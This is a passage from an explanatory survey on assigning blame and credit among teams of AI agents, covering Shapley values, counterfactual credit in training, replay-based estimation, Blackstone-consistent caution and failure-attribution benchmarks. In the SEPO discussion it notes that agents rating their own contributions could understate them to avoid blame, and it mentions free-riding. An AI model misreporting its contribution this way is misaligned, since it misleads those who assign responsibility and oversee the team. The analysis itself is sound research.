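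However, it may stop at a poor outcome. Suppose two AI agents can store data on a shared server, where the expected harm from leaks is 9 whether one or both use it. On separate servers, the expected harm would be 6 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. Sharing gives the lowest total, but the Shapley value would assign agent 2 a share of 4.5, so it prefers its own server. Agent 1 would then be assigned all 9 on the shared server, so it leaves too, and the total harm rises to 10. In some cases that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite, even the best equilibrium under a weighted Shapley value achieves only half the possible benefit.

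The marginal contribution rule, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call it, instead assigns each agent blame for the harm it adds. The total harm is then the potential, so the arrangement with the least harm is always an equilibrium. In the server example, neither agent would gain by leaving the shared server, but the rule assigns no blame to either, because removing just one of them would leave the harm at 9.

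The guarantee for least-cost care covers more rules than this theorem does because fault-based shares can also depend on what each agent should have done. In Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' model, shares depend only on who uses a resource.

Mu and Najib define an agent's utility as its payoff minus λ times its Shapley blame, where λ is how much the agent cares about blame. They show that for objectives such as avoiding a crash, a computer can find an equilibrium using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

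In their example of two cars at a snowy junction, suppose that a crash costs 10, λ is also 10, and not braking saves each car time worth 1. If the cars bear the cost of a crash only through blame, the first car brakes, because its blame for not braking would cost it at least 4.8. The second car stops poorly, so once the first car brakes, its blame for not braking costs only 0.8, and it doesn't brake. This outcome has the lowest total cost, 3, compared with 3.2 if both brake. If λ were above 12.5, both would brake, even though the second car's braking would cost more than it saved.

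### Training language models on credit and blame

Developers who train teams of language models usually give every agent the same reward for the team's result. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this hides what each agent contributed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that it can encourage free-riding.

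A shared reward is difficult to learn from because it is noisy. When one agent does well and the team succeeds, training also reinforces whatever the other agents happened to do. Holmström's theorem doesn't explain this difficulty, because every agent receives the whole reward rather than a share of it, just as each agent in the earlier example could be charged the whole harm.

Li and colleagues' method, CCPO, reduces this noise by subtracting the score the team would have got without the agent. They prove that this leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, as long as the subtracted score doesn't depend on what the agent did. This is also why the "own avoidable harm" rule gives good incentives. By the same theorem, any free-riding under a shared reward comes from random variation between runs, not from a systematic incentive.

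The method was tested on pairs of agents in which a "Thinker" reasons about a mathematics problem and a "Solver" writes the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
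| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

On MATH500, the gains are small but consistent. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the large changes there amount to four to six answers. Li and colleagues trained each version once, and CCPO used extra computation. With a different training algorithm, CCPO lowered an OLMo 3 model's MATH500 score from 87.0 to 84.4. The results suggest that individual credit often helps, but not that it is reliably better.

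Their other method, SEPO, includes an explicit blame term. The two agents rate their own and each other's contributions. If the answer is wrong, both receive −1, and an agent whose rated contribution was larger than usual for that problem loses a little more. On MATH500, the smallest Qwen model scored 59.2 with SEPO and 57.8 with a shared reward, while OLMo 3 scored 87.0 with either. Because the agents supply the ratings, an agent that expects the answer to be wrong has a reason to understate its contribution.

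SHARP, the training method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, combines a shared reward with individual credit and a reward for valid tool use. It averaged 32.56 on four tests of search and reasoning, compared with 30.81 for the best team trained on shared rewards without individual credit. On MuSiQue, one of the four tests, the score was 47.0 without individual credit, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only and 50.8 with both. The share of calls to worker agents that made the result worse fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent.

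SHARP gives the planner the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero. A call that ruins the answer therefore lowers the planner's individual credit no more than a call that achieves nothing, so this credit gives the planner no extra reason to avoid harmful calls. The shared reward still does, because it falls when the answer is wrong.

He and colleagues examine how scoring affects care when several copies of a model report findings and the team submits the combined list. Suppose the list has r claims, of which h are true, and there are t true findings in all. An agent considers adding a claim that is true with probability q.

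- If the score is recall, h/t, any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score, so the agent has no reason to be careful.
- If the score is F1, 2h/(r + t), the claim changes the expected score to 2(h + q)/(r + 1 + t). This is an improvement only if q is more than half the current F1 score.
- If a true claim adds 1/t and a false one subtracts c/t, the agent should report the claim only if q is above c/(1 + c).

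The penalty c therefore sets the standard of care. With c at 1, an agent should report claims that are more likely true than false, and with c at 3, it should be at least 75 per cent sure. The Shapley value preserves the 75 per cent threshold, because agents that make the same claim split its reward or penalty equally. Credit based on removing one agent at a time does not preserve it, because when two agents make the same false claim, neither is penalised.

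Yang and colleagues propose a different training signal for failed runs. An evaluator finds the first mistake, and training then penalises harmful steps and rewards later attempts to repair the damage. In the purchase order example, B would be rewarded for questioning A's forecast, even if the company still lost money. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the idea in experiments.

Assigning credit can also change agents' behaviour without training them. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) describes a procedure in which self-interested language-model agents negotiate and redistribute rewards according to estimated Shapley values, so that each agent gains by cooperating.

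Some developers want to credit individual messages as well as whole agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, includes only one method that estimates how the result would have changed without a particular message. This method needs more computation as runs get longer and contain more messages.

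## Estimating shares from incomplete evidence

All of these rules start from a harm game, but an investigator observes only one history. In the faulty purchase order, the company's records show the actual loss of $120,000, and the empty coalition causes no harm, so the investigator has to estimate the other six of the game's 2³ entries. With 20 agents, the investigator would have to estimate more than a million entries.

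### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over orders, so an investigator can estimate it from a random sample of them. Castro, Gómez and Tejada described this method in 2009:

1. Put the agents in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time and record how much harm each one adds.
3. Repeat this many times and average each agent's figures.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the error. If an agent adds between 0 and 1 in every order, and the investigator draws m orders independently, then

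probability of an error of t or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2mt²).

For an error of 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 5 per cent when m = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), so about 740 sampled orders keep the error under 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If 1 stands for the whole loss of $120,000, the error is under $6,000.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula, but the guarantee covers only one agent's share. 1,337 orders are enough for all 20 agents' shares to be that accurate at once. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

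Each order also requires up to n − 1 new entries. For 20 agents, 738 orders require at most 14,022 entries, about 1.3 per cent of the table. With 13 agents or fewer, 738 orders could require more entries than the full table contains, so an investigator may as well calculate the shares exactly.

Small shares take much larger samples to estimate accurately. The Shapley value assigns each of the 100 fishermen 0.01 of the harm, so an error of 0.05 would be five times the share.

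### Running the agents again

Investigators can often rerun AI agents, unlike towns or factories. Lu and colleagues ran every coalition of their small teams. A team of six has 63 coalitions, and testing each one three times on 100 tasks took 18,900 runs. The results show how much each agent matters on average. For a single incident, Yang and colleagues propose keeping the original record up to the first turn of an agent outside the coalition. From then on, the coalition's members write new messages with fixed random seeds, and the absent agents give a standard output or none.

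Language models can respond differently to the same input, so each replay is a random sample. If each replay is scored as either a failure or a success, an agent's measured contribution in one order can be −1, 0 or 1. This range is twice as wide as before, so the same guarantee takes four times as many orders, or about 2,950. For 20 agents, that is about 59,000 runs. At ten cents each, they would cost $5,900, which is too much for a failed restaurant booking but little compared with a large lawsuit.

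Shah reruns a coalition each time it comes up, because reusing one result would carry the same random outcome into every order and make the estimate look more certain than it is. In the test where a failure required two faulty steps, this method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. The shares added up to 0.909, compared with a correct total of 0.91.

Redoing one step also changes what happens afterwards. A harmless early step can seem important because redoing it gives a later, faulty step another chance to go right. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a fresh attempt still reliably changes the result.

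A replay also has to start from exactly the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a test in which tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. When tools failed 5 per cent of the time, runs from the saved copies differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states. When tools failed 20 per cent of the time, they differed for 20 of the 24. Runs from copies of the same state always matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The copies had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

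Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers who attribute failures to report how closely their restored runs match the original. This is reasonable, especially if the results are used to decide who pays. An exact match may be impossible when another company hosts the model, in which case investigators would have to compare the distribution of results over many runs.

### Cheaper substitutes

Asking a language model what would have happened costs much less than a replay. Lu and colleagues had a judge model predict how a team would do without some of its agents. On PlanCraft, this used about a fifth as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of running a model) as replays did. But the predictions differed from real runs in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success where the team failed. More capable judges were not consistently better. Sampling more coalitions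 would not correct the bias towards predicting success, because it only reduces random error.

Removing one agent at a time worked better. It used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer resources than methods that use many coalitions, and it usually ranked the agents in a similar order. The main exception was WorkBench, a test of office tasks, where two agents had the same role. Removing either one made little difference because the other could do its work. Own avoidable harm has the same weakness when several agents could each have caused a harm.

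### Causes that are not on the list

Even a complete table of agents can leave out a cause. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a payment agent that closes a case because it has no record of the customer's payment. The payment had gone through, but the message confirming it was lost. If the table includes only agents' actions, any loss it accounts for must be assigned to an agent.

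Sharma created 545 test cases with known causes, 365 of which were caused by faulty messages. A method that could change only the agent's actions blamed the agent in all 365 and charged it $114,383 in total. Sharma then treated the messages as players too. Repairing one message at a time found the cause in most cases, but in none of the 70 where either of two faults was enough to cause the failure. The Shapley value identified the cause in all 365, and estimates from sampled orders of the players were within 1.88 per cent of the exact values.

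The agents in this study were fixed programs, so every replay was exact. Language models would add random error, but the problem of missing causes would remain. That problem matters for damages because the faulty message system may belong to a firm that isn't on the list.

### Blackstone consistency

Some uncertainty remains even if replay works perfectly, because the records may not show what each agent did. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent should not get more blame just because its behaviour is uncertain. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Formally, every agent's estimated share must satisfy

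estimated b(i) ≤ b(i),

where b(i) is the share the same rule would assign if everyone's behaviour were known.

To avoid blaming any agent too much, Triantafyllou and colleagues list every behaviour that fits the evidence. They then assign each agent, separately, the lowest share of blame it would get under any behaviour on the list. If the list includes the true behaviour, no agent receives more than its true share.

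Suppose the log from the purchase order case is damaged, and we can't tell which of B and C placed the order and which reviewed it. The table shows the Shapley shares in thousands of dollars.

| Assumption | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B placed the order | 70 | 40 | 10 | 120 |
| C placed the order | 70 | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Lowest share for each agent | 70 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Simplified calculation | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

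An investigator who guesses wrong charges the reviewer $40,000 instead of $10,000. Averaging the two possibilities charges B and C $25,000 each, so whichever one reviewed the order pays $15,000 too much. The cautious method avoids both overcharges but leaves $30,000 unallocated.

The last row uses a shortcut from Triantafyllou and colleagues' experiments. Because the exact lowest share can be difficult to find, they calculate the lowest possible value of each contribution separately and then average those values. A's share falls to $60,000 because the calculation combines facts from both versions of events, and those facts cannot all be true together. The shortcut is still Blackstone-consistent, but it allocates even less.

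A weaker method only prevents the total from being too high. It calculates everyone's share from the plausible behaviour with the best joint result. In this example, the loss is the same in both versions, so the method could use either and might charge the reviewer $40,000.

Blackstone consistency can reward operators for losing records. If B placed the order and its operator loses the log, B's bill falls from $40,000 to $10,000. A court could avoid this by applying the principle only to operators that kept adequate logs. Grouping agents by operator can also remove the uncertainty. If one firm runs both B and C, it owes $45,000 whichever of them placed the order.

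### How cautious estimates performed

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested these methods in two simulations. The first was the grid in which two agents steer a single figure. In the second, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level, scoring a point when two are on each level and losing one otherwise. The researchers added errors of various sizes to their estimates of the agents' behavior, then compared the resulting shares with the true ones.

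Using the single best estimate of behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. One likely reason is that shares cannot be negative, so errors can only add blame to an agent that deserves none. The cautious Shapley method never gave any agent too much blame, but it allocated less of the harm as uncertainty grew. The method that limits only the total did allocate more of the harm, but it sometimes gave an agent more than its true share.

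The other rules also allocated less blame when the researchers made them cautious. Average participation stayed closest to its own exact results, although it allocated less than the Shapley value. Own avoidable harm allocated nothing even when uncertainty was fairly low, because it depends on a single comparison for each agent, and a modest error can reduce the lowest plausible difference to zero.

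The cautious calculation also takes more computing time. With four agents, it took about 92 seconds on a laptop, while the exact Shapley calculation took about 2. Larger teams would need faster methods.

### Finding a single culprit

Most research on failures in teams of language models tries to identify one agent and one step. The best-known test is Who&When (2025). According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), it contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive error. A method has to name both from each log.

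The task is difficult, and Shah puts the best early accuracy in identifying the step at about 14 per cent. In *DeFA* (2026), which uses all 184 logs, three newer models read each log step by step. They named the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent. About 60 per cent of their answers were within three steps of the correct step.

Specialised methods do better. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained on replays and deliberately inserted faults, that beat much larger general models by up to 18.18 per cent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) describes a method that traces how errors spread, and reports that it had the best step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When. Step accuracy was still well below agent accuracy for every method.

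Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because most teams are small. *POIROT* (2026) uses 121 of the automatically generated cases, of which 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four, so choosing an agent at random would be right about 36 per cent of the time.

Better records help too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark that includes the agents' inputs, their outputs and the context in which they ran. According to *TelemetrySuffBench*, the fuller records improved results by up to 76.5 per cent.

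People labeled the failures in Who&When by reading the logs. The labels in *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, come from experiments. Its designers replay the start of a successful run exactly, insert one error and let the run continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they keep the case only if the error turns success into failure. The resulting benchmark has 12,326 failed runs with known causes.

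However, inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined three benchmarks, including Who&When Pro, and found that simple predictors could match or beat GPT-4.1, an older language model, without comparing steps. On a benchmark that mixes both kinds of error, a program that read one turn at a time did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but worse on natural ones. High accuracy on inserted errors may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on real incidents.

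### Why a culprit is not a division

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show how to divide a harm. In the purchase order case, only a true forecast from A would have prevented the whole loss, so a method for finding the decisive error should identify A. If the loss were divided on that basis, A would be charged $120,000 instead of its Shapley share of $70,000, and B and C would pay nothing for failing to do their checks.

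Some failures have no decisive error. If two votes are needed to halt a faulty software update and none of four agents votes to halt it, correcting one agent's vote would not stop the update. Who&When Pro is unlikely to include such a case, because it is built by selecting failures that one correction would have prevented.

*POIROT* comes closer to handling joint harm. In its own test environments, several components can be faulty at once, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies exactly those components. But the answer still only marks each component as faulty or not, so it would not distinguish a careless reviewer from the agent that invented the forecast. One name or a short list may be enough for an engineer who wants to know where to start, but a court dividing damages needs to know each agent's share.

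### Dividing delays among robots

*Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2023) does estimate amounts. It simulates robots that follow planned routes across a grid of 144 squares, as in an automated warehouse. Some robots run one to three steps early or late, and others wait when a robot blocks their way. The harm is how far behind schedule the latest robot is at the end. The players are the individual faults instead of the robots, and a simulator can calculate the delay with any set of faults removed.

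An exact Shapley calculation took 0.05 seconds on average for 6 faults but 36 seconds for 13. To save time, Natan and colleagues look for "useful repairs", small sets of faults whose removal would have reduced the delay. They use the Shapley value to divide the blame within each set, scale each set's shares to add up to 1, and combine the results.

Across 58,320 simulated failures, estimating shares from useful repairs with sets of up to four faults took 0.59 seconds on average, compared with 1.07 for random sampling and 7.02 for the exact calculation. The average error, measured as the distance between the estimated and exact lists of shares, was 0.130 for this method and 0.151 for random sampling. Using sets of up to three faults was even faster, but less accurate than random sampling.

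Natan and colleagues note that the method does not converge on the Shapley value. Applying it to the purchase order shows how large the remaining error can be. The shares are in thousands of dollars.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful repairs of one fault | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Useful repairs of up to two faults | 50 | 44.2 | 25.8 |
| Useful repairs of up to three faults | 52.9 | 43.6 | 23.6 |
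| Shapley value | 70 | 40 | 10 |

Even with every possible set included, C pays more than twice its Shapley share. After scaling, each small set counts as much as the whole team, so C's ability to prevent $30,000 by itself counts in full. The method is useful for finding which delays matter in a busy warehouse but less suitable for calculating what someone owes.

### Which axioms survive approximation

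Suppose the absolute errors in the agents' shares never add up to more than ε. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that if the exact rule satisfies full allocation, symmetry, the null player axiom or the core condition, the estimate satisfies the same condition to within ε. The bound is 2ε for contribution monotonicity and performance monotonicity, because they compare two cases and the estimate can be wrong in both.

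If ε is $6,000, the shares can add up to as much as $6,000 more or less than the total, two symmetric agents' shares can differ by up to $6,000, and an agent that did no harm can be charged up to $6,000. An agent can also be charged up to $12,000 less in one case than in another, even though it contributed more in the first.

The guarantee weakens quickly in large teams because ε bounds the combined error across all shares. If each of 20 agents' shares is accurate to within 0.05, the errors could add up to 1, the whole harm.

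Individual methods can do better than this. The table shows which axioms hold exactly under three ways of estimating the Shapley value, assuming that adding an agent never reduces the harm.

| Axiom | Sampled orders | Useful repairs | Lowest plausible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full allocation | Yes | Yes, if there is a useful repair | No |
| Null player axiom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | No | Yes | No |
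| Contribution monotonicity | Yes, if both cases use the same orders | No | No |

In each sampled order, the agents' contributions add up to the harm, so their averages do too. An agent that never adds to the harm gets zero. But chance may put one of two identical factories first more often, so their shares can differ slightly. Shah reduces this problem by pairing each order with its reverse, which makes the shares equal when there are two agents.

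Useful repairs treat identical agents the same, but scaling makes one agent's share depend on harm that others caused. If the warehouse rent in the purchase order had been $60,000 instead of $30,000, C's share would have risen from $23,600 to $28,600, even though only A's fault led to the lease. If each agent is charged its lowest plausible share, two otherwise identical agents can pay different amounts because one kept better records.

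Young's theorem implies that any method that sometimes departs from the Shapley value must violate full allocation, symmetry or contribution monotonicity. Sampling the orders in which agents are added is the best choice for damages when the harm game is known but too large for an exact calculation, because the violation of symmetry shrinks as the sample grows. In convex games, the sampled shares are also in the core, as the Shapley value is. Replays add random error to the game's harm values, so even an agent that made no difference may seem to owe a small amount.
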